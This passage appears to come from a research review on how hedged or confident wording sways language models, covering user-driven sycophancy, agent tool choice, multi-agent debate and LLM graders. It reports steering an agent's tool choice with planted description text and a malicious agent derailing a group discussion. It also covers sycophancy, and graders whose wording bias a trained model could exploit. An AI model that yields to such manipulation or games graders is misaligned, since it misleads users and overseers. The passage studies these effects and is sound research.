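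All the claims in EoBench are false, so it can't show whether "might" also makes a model reject true claims. The filter further limits the test to questions the model can already answer correctly. People who read a chatbot's answers seem most likely to respond to a hedge when they have a good alternative, and the models in EoBench always had one. A model that has no information about a subject might accept a hedged claim because it has no better answer.

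### Questions without a right answer

By contrast, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested questions with no established answer. They asked six models about moral disputes posted on Reddit, about which of two machine-written answers was better, and about contentious debate questions such as whether video games make kids smarter. The prompt nudged the model toward one side or the other with low certainty (possibility, as in "I think maybe"), medium certainty (probability) or high certainty ("I'm certain").

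They were measuring sycophancy, a model's tendency to move toward whatever view the user expresses. For a yes-or-no question, their score is:

S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | nudged toward yes) + τ) / (P(yes | nudged toward no) + τ)]

Here τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. If a model answers "Yes" to 60% of the questions after a nudge toward yes and to 30% after a nudge toward no, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A model that answers "Yes" equally often after both nudges scores 0.

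Sycophancy generally rose with the user's certainty. These are some of the results that Bhalla and Gligorić use to illustrate the pattern and its exceptions:

| Model and task | Form of the nudge | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, moral disputes | Plain declarative | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, moral disputes | Imperative | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, debate questions | Imperative | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
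| Gemma, debate questions | Question | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Llama, comparing answers | Statement with a tag | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Llama, comparing answers | Question | −0.003 | 0.055 | 0.023 |

In the three rows that rise steadily, most of the increase comes between low and medium certainty. This only loosely resembles the EoBench result, where the hedge had a clearer effect than the booster, because the middle level here is "probably" and not a plain statement. The effect can be large. When Llama compared answers after an imperative nudge, its score rose from 0.28 at low certainty to 1.83 at high certainty.

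Mistral's score reached 5.97 on one set of comparisons, nominally a nearly millionfold difference. The nudge clearly had an enormous effect, but the exact values of scores this large depend mostly on the choice of τ. A score this high is only possible if the model almost always followed the nudge in one direction and never gave the opposing answer, which leaves τ as the denominator. If Mistral had given that answer just once in the 500 prompts, the score would have been about 2.7.

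Certainty sometimes backfired. On the debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.35 when the user sounded most certain, meaning it said "Yes" less than half as often when nudged toward yes as when nudged toward no. No other model had a negative average on any task.

*Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), found a more uniform pattern, with sycophancy rising steadily as users expressed more certainty. Sycophancy was also much higher for statements than for questions, and higher when users spoke in the first person. Rephrasing the user's statement as a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

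Bhalla and Gligorić also found that an explicit instruction against sycophancy was unreliable and helped least when the user sounded most certain. It worked better to have the model reason through what it would have said if the user had suggested the opposite. On the debate questions, this brought most models' scores close to zero at every level of certainty. Prompting a model to approach the question differently can therefore remove most of the effect of the user's certainty.

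These experiments make it likely that a user's certainty affects a model's answers more on matters of opinion than on known facts. On a debate question, little favors one side over the other, so even slight pressure can decide the answer. On a factual question, the user's certainty has to outweigh what the model learned in training. It's also harder to call agreement a mistake when the question is a matter of opinion.

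### When certainty prompts a correction

A model may even be more likely to contradict a user's false claim when the user sounds completely certain of it. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. They used 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing the belief.

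Six of the expressions stated a percentage, from "I am 0% confident" to "I am 100% confident". The five largest models usually confirmed the user's belief when the percentage was 80 or lower. At 100%, their accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while their accuracy on true statements hardly changed.

In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of the responses set out to check whether X was true instead of what the user believed. When X was false, those responses were right about the user's belief 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to fact-check, accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81% for the four ordinary belief verbs, such as "think" and "suppose".

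This is indirect evidence about acceptance, because these prompts asked whether the user held the belief, not whether X was true. But a model that refuses to confirm that the user holds a belief because the belief is false has not accepted the claim, despite the user's confidence. The pattern resembles the finding that people rely less on "I'm absolutely certain it's" than on a plain answer.

Certainty can't be the whole explanation, however, because models had trouble with expressions at both ends of the scale. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 49 points higher on true statements than on false ones for "I am certain", 50 points higher for "I vaguely remember", and only 28 points higher for "I believe".

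### Choosing between two tools

Many language models now act as agents, choosing and using software tools to complete a task. A model usually picks a tool by reading a short description written by the tool's developer. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. They tested both orders because models strongly prefer the first tool listed.

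Faghih and colleagues got the largest effect from a single added sentence when it described the tool as "the most effective function for this purpose" and said it "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both used the edited tool more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool without the sentence. Faghih and colleagues also tested the two halves of the sentence separately. The table gives the share of test cases in which the model used each tool correctly. The top row, where both descriptions were identical, averages the results for the first and second positions.

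| Text added to one description | GPT-4.1: edited tool / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited tool / original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% / 46.9% | 38.4% / 38.4% |
| "should be called whenever possible" | 71.5% / 23.6% | 49.8% / 25.4% |
| "the most effective function" | 79.5% / 18.0% | 58.1% / 18.2% |
| Both | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |

The sevenfold figure compares use of the edited tool with use of its rival. Use of the edited tool rose by a factor of about 1.7 in both models, from 47% to 78% and from 38% to 67%. The sevenfold ratio is higher because the rival tool lost most of its use at the same time.

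Adding the instruction to the quality claim didn't increase GPT-4.1's use of the edited tool. GPT-4.1 sometimes called both tools in the same test case, but it did so less often when the instruction was included. Qwen2.5-7B almost never called both tools, and it used the edited tool somewhat more with the instruction than with the quality claim alone.

None of this isolates the effect of verbal certainty. The sentence makes an unhedged claim about quality, but the original description makes no quality claim to compare it with. "Most effective" also implies that the other tool is worse, which is new (although false) information, since the two tools are identical. "Should be called" is an instruction to the model. A test of certainty would keep the quality claim and vary only its wording, from "may be the most effective" through "is" to "is definitely".

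Other edits suggest that favourable content accounts for much of the effect. GPT-4.1 used a tool 4.8 times as often as its rival when the description added only the modest, plainly worded claim that the tool "is maintained", slightly more than the 4.4 times for "the most effective function". For Qwen2.5-7B, "is maintained" made almost no difference. Across ten models, rewriting the description in a professional or casual tone barely affected use.

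### "Requires", "expects" and "recommends"

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) came closer to isolating directive force by changing the verb in a rule. The models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to recommend one of five printer toner suppliers. A note from the legal department described a state regulation favouring suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. A model complied if it recommended a certified supplier.

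The seven verb phrases ranged from "must use" and "requires" through "should use" and "expects" to "recommends" and "encourages". Okamoto and colleagues ran 25 trials for each phrase at each of four levels of enforcement. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, complied every time under all seven. Qwen 3.5 Flash only dropped when the note used "encourages" and mentioned no fine, and then to 64%. Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 were more sensitive:

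| Model and verb | No fine mentioned | Small fine, audit unlikely | Medium fine, audit possible | Large fine, audit likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, "expects" | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok, "recommends" | 8% | 24% | 88% | 100% |
| Grok, "encourages" | 0% | 4% | 64% | 92% |
| DeepSeek, "expects" | 96% | 75% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, "recommends" | 78% | 64% | 88% | 88% |

Grok's compliance stayed high as the verb weakened to "expects", then collapsed at "recommends", but only when the fine was small or absent. With a large fine, Grok complied every time, even under "recommends". DeepSeek's compliance fell much less, by an average of 12 points. Each figure is based on at most 25 trials, so DeepSeek's individual drops could easily be noise, although all four go in the same direction.

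Grok arguably read the rule correctly, because changing the verb changes the rule. If a state only recommends certified suppliers, a company that buys from a cheaper one breaks no law. For the same reason, GPT-OSS's perfect score is not obviously a good result. It kept recommending a supplier at nearly twice the price even when the state merely encouraged using it.

Okamoto and colleagues also compared a rule that "requires" certified suppliers with a note that only mentioned a regulation covering such purchases. When neither version mentioned a fine, compliance fell from 100% with the rule to 60% with the note in Grok, 32% in Gemma 4 and 96% in GPT-OSS. The note never says that the regulation requires certified suppliers, so a model has to work that out, although the paper describes the two versions as having the same content. Some of the fall may therefore come from the missing information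 rather than the less commanding tone.

Even a strongly worded rule didn't guarantee compliance. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance with the "requires" rule fell from 100% to 34% when the note also said that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400.

All of the notes expressed equal certainty that the regulation existed. An experiment on verbal certainty would compare "the state now requires" with "I think the state now requires". A model might comply less with the second wording because the regulation seemed less likely to exist, even though the instruction was equally strong.

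### From users' claims to other models' text

Whether these results apply to text written by another model depends partly on how the receiving model gets that text. In EoBench, the plain, hedged and boosted sentences have no label identifying who wrote them. If a program copies one model's answer into another model's prompt without a label, the second model receives much the same kind of input. The most likely difference is that real answers are longer than a template and often give reasons, which may matter more than a "might" or a "definitely".

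Labeling a claim with its source can change the result. In EoBench, claims from "the World Factbook" ranked high and claims that "my brother believes" ranked low. But *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users moved the model by expressing an opinion, and that claiming to be an expert made little difference. The two findings are compatible if models give weight to a named outside source but not to a user's claim to be an expert. Models might treat a label such as "another AI model answered" like either one.

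Tool descriptions differ even more from ordinary answers, because a model choosing between two identical tools must pick one and has no knowledge that favours either. When a model reads another model's answer to a factual question, it can reject that answer and give its own.

The closest direct test is *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (2024), in which one model answers a question after seeing an answer that another model advocates. The advocated answer made the answering model overconfident, whether or not it was correct or came with an explanation. The answering model's susceptibility was related to how well it performed on the task. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises earlier work of this kind as showing that stated confidence, explanations and the authority of the source all affect a model's susceptibility. The models tested are now more than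 two years old, and stating a level of confidence is not the same as hedging.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) also presents advice as coming from another language model, but varies the adviser's stated accuracy instead of the wording of the advice. The prompt might describe the adviser as right 70% of the time, which gives the receiver explicit information about reliability that a hedge or booster only implies.

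*Who Flips?* (2026) challenges models with counterarguments written by the same model or a different one, which is closer to how models encounter each other's text in practice. It counts hedges and confident phrases in the models' responses, but treats the results as correlations. A model may write "might" because it is already close to changing its answer, in which case the word predicts the change but doesn't cause it.

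A receiver that knows its partner's record may rely less on how certain the partner sounds. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven recent models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide when to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. The models could learn from the partner's successes and failures, and each action had a downside. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios, while the weakest model did so in 57%. People who could see an adviser's accuracy for free stopped responding to the adviser's confidence. An experiment could test whether models do the same by giving the receiver its partner's track record and varying only how certain the partner sounds.

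## When several models discuss a question, does the most confident one win?

The most confident model in a group tends to have the most influence, but the evidence for this comes from probabilities the models report, not from how certain their messages sound. A model can shape the result of a discussion by persuading the others or by refusing to change its own answer, and sounding certain would mainly help it persuade.

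### How a discussion works

Researchers call each participant an agent. The agents are often copies of one model, which can still give different answers because models choose their words partly at random. A typical discussion has five steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
2. Each agent reads the messages of the other agents, its peers.
3. Each agent reconsiders and either keeps its answer or changes it.
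4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. A program counts the final answers and picks the most common one.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study how a malicious agent can mislead a group of models discussing a question. In every round they also ask each agent for its belief, a probability for each possible answer, such as 70% for A and 10% each for B, C and D. These probabilities can reveal a large shift even when the agent's answer stays the same, as when its belief in A falls from 90% to 55%.

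### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

To describe how these beliefs change, Abedini and colleagues used the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an equation that social scientists developed for opinions in human groups. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, used the same equation to investigate why some agents have more influence than others. It calculates an agent's next belief from three parts:

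next belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × α × current belief + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × weighted average of peers' beliefs

- Stubbornness (γ) is the pull of the belief that the agent held before the discussion.
- Retention (α) is the share of the remainder that goes to the agent's current belief.
- The peer weights set how much each peer counts in the average. They add up to 1.

Suppose an agent's initial and current belief in answer A are both 0.3, its stubbornness is 0.2 and its retention is 0.5. One peer's belief in A is 0.9 and the other's is 0.2. With equal peer weights, the peers' average is 0.55, and the agent's next belief is:

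0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.22 = 0.40

If the agent instead gives the first peer a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the peers' weighted average rises to 0.76 and the agent's next belief rises to 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.304 = 0.484. The extra weight on the first peer nearly doubles the change in the agent's belief, from 0.10 to 0.184.

The agents read and write ordinary text and don't do this calculation themselves. The researchers afterwards fit γ, α and the peer weights to the beliefs the agents reported. A large peer weight therefore shows that an agent moved toward a peer, but not why it moved.

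The equation fits the discussions closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.002. But with five agents it has 25 adjustable values, which Bause and colleagues fit separately for each question. A question with three options and five rounds of discussion gives at most 50 independent numbers to fit, so the close match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

If the agents repeat the same update enough times, their beliefs normally settle, and the group's average belief becomes a weighted average of their initial beliefs. Bause and colleagues measure an agent's influence by its weight in that average.

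An agent can have a lot of influence in this sense without being persuasive. For example, if two agents have only each other as peers, retention is zero, and their stubbornness is 0.4 and 0.1, the more stubborn agent's initial belief ends up with about 83% of the weight. Each agent gives the other the same peer weight, so the difference comes entirely from the first agent's greater stubbornness. Abedini and colleagues found that a single agent instructed to keep defending a wrong answer could take over a discussion.

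### Reported confidence and influence

Bause and colleagues ran five-round discussions among five agents, who could all read each other's messages. They used three models (GPT-5.4 Mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5) and asked them 300 difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro, 300 questions from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 100 from CommonsenseQA. They repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

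They calculated each agent's confidence from its initial belief:

confidence = 1 − H / log d

Here d is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy of the belief, which measures how widely the agent spreads its probability. On a question with four options, the formula gives these scores:

| Belief in A / B / C / D | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 0 |
| 70% / 10% / 10% / 10% | 0.32 |
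| 50% / 50% / 0% / 0% | 0.50 |
| 90% / 3.3% / 3.3% / 3.3% | 0.69 |

The score measures the agent's probabilities, not its wording, which can vary while the probabilities stay the same. It also differs from the everyday meaning of confidence. An agent that splits its probability equally between two of the four answers scores higher than one that gives a single answer 70%, because the first agent gives the other two answers no probability.

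The agents usually reached a consensus, and a few of them dominated it. An agent's confidence predicted its influence, but its confidence relative to the others was a better predictor. Bause and colleagues define relative confidence as an agent's score divided by the second-highest score in the group. An agent with a score of 0.6 has a relative confidence of 2 if the second-highest score is 0.3, but only 1.09 if it is 0.55.

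Bause and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how much influence each agent had. On test data the forests reached an R² of 0.7, meaning that they accounted for about 70% of the variation in influence. This figure doesn't measure the effect of confidence alone, because the forests also used how closely each agent agreed with the group at the start and how strongly it believed in the correct answer, which the other agents had no way of knowing.

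A second set of forests predicted whether a given agent would be the most influential, with 90% accuracy. Always answering "no" would be about 80% accurate, since only one agent in five can be the most influential.

Confident agents were less likely to give up their answer for the majority's, and the most stubborn agents had the most influence. This explains at least part of the link between confidence and influence. Confident agents also tended to receive larger peer weights, so the other agents moved toward them.

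It is less clear how the other agents recognised a confident one. Bause and colleagues write that the agents do not explicitly communicate their initial beliefs, but their description of the prompt could mean that agents share their probabilities along with their answers. If the agents saw each other's probabilities, those could have influenced them regardless of the wording. If they didn't, they could judge confidence only from the messages, and a confident agent's message may have contained better reasons as well as fewer hedges.

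Bause and colleagues also suggest that *perceived* confidence matters, because an agent's influence changed with the role they assigned it. Some agents played a doctor, a mathematician or an excellent teacher, while others played a careless student or a "rookie" and were told that they always make mistakes. But the researchers did not measure how confident these agents sounded to the others. The careless student could have lost influence by arguing badly or giving in quickly, even if its messages sounded as certain as the doctor's.

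### Forceful falsehoods

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) varied how certain the agents' wording sounded. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and gave one agent the correct answer to explain in a neutral tone. A second agent had to defend a false answer forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. A third agent read both messages in random order and chose between them. For example, when asked about a historic Spanish football club whose name starts with "Real", the second agent replied "It is the legendary club, Real Madrid!!", although the correct answer was Real Unión.

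All three agents used the same model in each test. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the third agent sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence. To measure this, Agarwal and Khanna introduced the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, or CW-POR:

CW-POR = total confidence in the wrong choices / total confidence in all choices

Suppose the choosing agent picks the false answer on 4 of 10 questions, with a confidence of 0.3 each time, and the true answer on the other 6, with a confidence of 0.8 each time. It is wrong 40% of the time, but its CW-POR is 1.2 / (1.2 + 4.8), or 20%.

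The weights in CW-POR measure the receiver's confidence in its choice, not the certainty of the message it read. Agarwal and Khanna calculate them by multiplying the receiver's reported confidence by the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. A high CW-POR means that the receiver was confident in its wrong choices.

The experiment also can't show that forceful wording caused those mistakes. The false answer was always forceful and the true one always neutral, and the choosing agent may have believed some of the misconceptions anyway. A better test would have both agents argue neutrally, then both forcefully, then with the original tones reversed. If the choosing agent picked the falsehood just as often when both sides were neutral, the forceful tone would have had no effect. Any difference could still come from emotion rather than verbal certainty, because the instructions asked for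 both.

Message length may matter too. For most of the models, CW-POR was lowest when the limit on each message was between 90 and 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter messages left out useful detail while longer ones left more room for rhetoric, but they didn't test this explanation.

### The most assertive model is not always the most influential

Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, analyzed the language of 7,500 simulated discussions. Groups of two, three or five different models read an online comment and agreed on a short label for its theme, a common task in social research. Each discussion lasted one to five rounds. To score a message's certainty, the researchers subtracted the number of hedges (words that express doubt) from the number of boosters (words that express confidence) and divided the result by the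 message's length.

All the models sounded more certain as the discussions went on. Mistral sounded the most certain. DeepSeek hedged the most, partly because its score included the reasoning it wrote before its answer.

Parfenova and colleagues measured influence by comparing each model's message with every other model's message from the previous round. If Gemma's new message resembled Llama's last one, they counted that as influence from Llama to Gemma. Gemma and DeepSeek were the main sources of influence in the early rounds. By the middle of the discussions, Llama 3.3 had become a stronger source, most noticeably for Gemma and Mistral.

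Mistral, the most assertive model, did not stand out as the most influential, while DeepSeek was an early leader despite hedging the most. This is weak evidence against the idea that the most certain-sounding model wins, because the five models differ in much more than their wording, and Parfenova and colleagues report no test of whether a model's more certain messages had more influence than its less certain ones.

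Two models may also write similar labels because they have read the same comment or are both following a third model, not because one is following the other. There was often no single correct label, so a model may have given up little by agreeing with a peer.

### Reasons and majorities

An agent can also win because it gives better reasons or because another agent already agrees with it. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested both possibilities using 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. Three copies of one model discussed each question, and the researchers repeated this with three models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters. Control agents reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing other agents' answers.

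To trace what changed an agent's mind, Batra and colleagues edited the messages it read. They measured how far each version shifted the agent from its own earlier answer, X, toward a peer's answer, Y:

shift = change in [log P(Y) − log P(X)]

Showing Qwen3.5-9B only the peer's answer produced a shift of 0.59, multiplying the odds of Y over X by about 1.8. Showing it only the peer's reasoning produced a shift of 1.31, multiplying the odds by about 3.7. Reasoning also had the larger effect in Gemma.

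The reasoning included any hedges and boosters the peer had written, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the argument from that of its tone. It does show that a peer's answer alone is much less persuasive than the text supporting it. The text also had less effect when the receiving agent saw its source described as unreliable.

Many agents settled on their new answer before writing any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among agents that went on to change their answer, the immediate answer already matched the eventual one 65% of the time in Qwen, 52% in Llama and 49% in Gemma. In the control group, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%. An agent's explanation is therefore often a poor guide to why it changed its answer.

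Majorities had an advantage too, though it was modest. When only two of the three agents initially agreed and the group later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority answer 73% to 83% of the time. If the group copied one of its members at random, this would happen 67% of the time. Otherwise, the group settled on the lone agent's answer or on one that nobody had given at first. Batra and colleagues didn't vary how certain the agents sounded, so they can't say whether a dissenter was more likely to win when it sounded more certain.

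Discussion was only about 1 percentage point more accurate than a vote on the initial answers in Qwen and Gemma. The gain in Llama was smaller and could have been due to chance. However, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control group.

Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as an effective number of voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

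Here ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they answer correctly. A group has three effective voters if the agents' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds of discussion on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the groups had between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without discussion. Three agents who agree after a long discussion therefore provide little more evidence than one agent.

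### When following the surest agent helps

Following the most confident agent helps when that agent is more likely to be right than the rest of the group. Bause and colleagues give a theoretical case in which one agent knows the answer and the others share a misconception. Suppose one agent assigns 90% probability to the right answer, while each of four others assigns it 10% and assigns 70% to the same wrong answer. Averaging their beliefs puts about 26% on the right answer and 57% on the wrong one, so the group would get the question wrong by averaging and right by following the most confident agent.

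If the 90% agent has the misconception, the same rule turns a correct group answer into a wrong one. Following one agent also gives up the main benefit of averaging, that unrelated errors partly cancel out. Bause and colleagues show that giving the better-informed agents more weight must improve the result enough to make up for this loss.

In their experiments, the agents with higher confidence scores tended to believe more strongly in the correct answer, but the benefits of discussion were small. With GPT-5.4 Mini and no special roles, accuracy on the exam questions was 80.4% when the researchers averaged the agents' initial beliefs and 82.6% after the discussion. On CommonsenseQA, it fell slightly, from 72.6% to 72.2%.

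Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to make confidence more useful by training agents to report it accurately. They started from an earlier theoretical result that, when every agent's answer counts equally, discussion on average neither raises nor lowers the agents' belief in the right answer. In that theory, each answer an agent reads adds one count for that answer, so if 40% of the answers are right, 40% of the new counts favour the right answer.

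Confidence can change this result. Suppose two agents are right and three are wrong, and each answer counts in proportion to the confidence its agent reports, from 0 to 10:

| Confidence of the two right agents | Confidence of the three wrong agents | Weight on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 16 / 28 = 57% |
| 9 | 9 | 18 / 45 = 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 8 / 32 = 25% |

In the first row, weighting by confidence turns a losing minority into a majority. In the second, everyone is equally confident, so the weights have no effect. The third row shows the danger of overconfidence among agents that are wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting raises the agents' average belief in the right answer, but their proof assumes that more confident answers are more often right.

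They did not expect ordinary models to meet that condition, so they trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. One reward favoured high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Before scaling, an agent that reported 90% confidence lost 0.11 points if its answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. A second reward, for correct answers, encouraged agents to use their peers' confidence well.

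Five agents then discussed questions over five turns, showing each other their answers and confidence scores. The agents in a comparison system had similar training but no reward for accurate confidence. Both systems started from a deliberately varied set of answers, which made it more likely that at least one was right.

| Model and questions | Ordinary discussion | Vote without discussion | Trained, no confidence reward | Trained with confidence reward |
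|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school maths | 84.7% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, common sense | 72.7% | 80.8% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen, graduate-level science | 33.9% | 33.5% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| Llama, school maths | 85.0% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama, common sense | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Llama, graduate-level science | 31.6% | 29.0% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

The last two columns give the fairest estimate of how much confidence contributed. Across all the tests that Zhu and colleagues report, the confidence reward changed accuracy by between −0.1 and 5.2 percentage points. On the two question sets not used in training, it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Confidence seems to help a little when agents have learned both to report it accurately and to use it.

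These agents exchanged numbers, which are less ambiguous than hedges and boosters. Training with numbers could still be a useful first step toward hedges that reflect how likely an agent is to be right.

### When everyone expects to win

Without this kind of training, models can become more confident when opposed. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, both models privately estimated their chance of winning. Their estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. Well-calibrated estimates would average 50%, since exactly one side wins each debate.

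In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended by giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. These cases are weaker evidence of overconfidence than the averages, because each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Two well-calibrated models could therefore occasionally both have good reason for optimism.

Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself:

| Version of the debate | Estimate after opening speech | Estimate after closing speech |
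|---|---|---|
| Against an equally capable opponent | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Same, with both estimates public | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Same as the first, but told the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Making the estimates public had almost no effect. Telling the models the odds removed their initial overconfidence on average, but their estimates still rose during the debate.

A model's chance of winning a debate is not the same as its chance of being right. The models also had to argue for assigned sides, which may have encouraged them to overrate their case. Their private estimates don't show how certain their speeches sounded.

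Still, the rise in confidence resembles the increasingly certain wording that Parfenova and colleagues found in cooperative discussions. If every agent becomes more confident as a discussion continues, confidence late in the discussion will be a weaker sign of which agent is right. A program that gives more weight to confident agents should therefore probably use the confidence they report before reading each other's messages.

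## Do models that grade answers prefer certain wording?

Most grader models accept a hedged answer less often than a plain one, even when the content is the same. Words that stress certainty don't help either, and an answer containing "definitely" usually does slightly worse than the plain version.

The graders in this section are models that accept or reject answers, much as a chatbot's users do, rather than models that score how certain a text sounds. Their verdicts affect published results. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, bases its scores entirely on verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sorts each answer into correct, partially correct, incorrect or not answered. Developers also use graders in training, so if a grader favors some wording, the model being trained can learn to use it.

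### Hedging a right answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) used 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing had given to factual questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o then added a booster to one copy of each answer and a hedge to another, using the 20 boosters and 20 hedges most common in real model outputs. Human annotators corrected any copies that sounded unnatural.

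Five grader models received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer to be graded, and replied "Yes" or "No" to whether that version was correct. The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that each grader marked correct.

| Grader | Right: plain | Right: boosted | Right: hedged | Wrong: plain | Wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
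| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Every grader graded hedged answers more strictly, whether the answers were right or wrong. Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured hedges and boosters, but their main table seems to have swapped GPT-4-turbo's figures for right and wrong answers. The figures above come from their separate results for the two sets of questions and fit the general pattern.

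The size of the effect varied a lot. Hedges lowered GPT-4o's score by 19 points when it graded GPT-4's right answers, but by only 6.6 points when it graded New Bing's. Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable graders are more robust, although GPT-4o did much worse here than Llama-3-70B.

About a fifth of the hedges were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" or "I don't know". A grader could reasonably count a response that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a refusal, even if it then gives an answer. Milder hedges might have had a smaller effect.

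Lee and colleagues also had the graders choose between a right and a wrong response to each of more than 800 instructions, this time without a reference answer. Hedging only the right response lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% for GPT-4o, from 88.5% to 72.0% for Llama-3-70B, and from 77.0% to 46.8%, worse than guessing, for Llama-3-8B. Hedging both responses changed each grader's accuracy by less than 4 points. The graders could still tell right from wrong, but they penalized responses that hedged.

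A grader's bias against hedged answers can reverse the ranking of two models. With Llama-3-70B as the grader, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, those responses won only 22.8% of the time. Both responses could be right in this test, so the grader may often have chosen between two equally good responses based on the hedges.

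### Telling the grader to ignore hedges

Lee and colleagues tried warning the graders that such expressions "may be deceiving", and separately had them reason step by step before the verdict. They report that both methods helped but didn't solve the problem. For Llama-3-70B, reasoning reduced the loss from hedging the right response from 16.5 points to 7.7 when the model chose between two responses, but increased the loss from 3.0 points to 13.6 when it graded GPT-4's right answers one at a time. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning also leads a grader to consider the hedge at greater length.

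A clearer definition of "correct" might work better. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses a grading prompt that counts an answer as correct if its leading choice is right, even if the answer hedges. For example, "I'm not sure, but it's Paris" counts as correct when the right answer is Paris. Answers without a leading choice get a separate label.

Graders still need some protection against answers that list several possibilities, because a model could otherwise raise its score by listing every plausible one. *SanSi* (2026) labels an answer "hedged" if it lists several candidates, one of them right, and doesn't count it as correct. An answer that names one candidate and expresses some doubt doesn't gain this advantage, so a grading scheme should distinguish it from a hedged one.

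### Newer graders

The bias persists in models from 2025, though it is fairly small in the better ones. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of responses that people had already compared and had a model rewrite them so that the better response sounded less assertive and the worse one more assertive. They then counted how many of each grader's correct choices became wrong.

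| Grader | Correct choices that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
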